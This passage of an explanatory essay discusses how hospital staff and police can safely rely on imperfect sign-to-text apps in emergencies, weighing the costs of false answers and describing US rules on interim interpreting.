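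The staff can improve on both by acting on the text only if it shows that the patient takes blood thinners. If it shows that she takes none, they carry on as if they didn't know. The 7 false answers then cause only a delay, so the tool is better however dangerous a false belief would be. The total harm is 15 with the tool and 60 with notes.

This rule works when the precaution does little harm, which isn't the case in some emergencies. Some strokes call for a drug that dissolves clots, and doctors may withhold it from a patient who takes blood thinners. If the patient's answer comes through as a false "yes", she could miss the treatment, while a false "no" could lead to bleeding in the brain. The staff need to check the answer against a blood test, her medical records or a list of drugs from her bag.

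The tool may also fail in an emergency room because the patient has a broken wrist, a drip in one arm or an oxygen mask over her mouth, or is lying where the phone's camera can't capture both hands. Nobody seems to have published a test of sign-to-text under such conditions. Staff should be able to tell within a few seconds whether it works at all by asking something they can check, such as the name on her wristband.

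The law generally lets doctors treat an unconscious patient without consent when a delay would endanger her life, so they don't need the tool for that. A conscious patient can still refuse. If the tool's text reads "no blood transfusion", the staff should stop and confirm it by any means they have, even if they suspect a mistranslation. They should be much slower to accept a "yes" to something irreversible.

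Police can make a similar distinction. If a house is burning, an officer can ask a deaf witness through a phone whether anyone else is inside, because the answer could save a life and firefighters can check it by looking. The question of who started the fire can wait for an interpreter.

American law accepts imperfect interpreting in an emergency, but only briefly. The federal rule published on Corada lets public bodies rely on an accompanying adult to interpret when there is an imminent threat to safety and no interpreter is available. Otherwise, they may do so only if the deaf person asks for it, the adult agrees and the arrangement is appropriate. They may use a child only in an emergency. For patients with limited English, a qualified interpreter should later confirm or supplement what the two sides told each other.

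The same practice would suit sign-to-text apps. Staff would call for an interpreter before opening the app, and write down their questions and the answers that appeared. When the interpreter arrived, staff would check those answers with the patient, starting with any they had already acted on.
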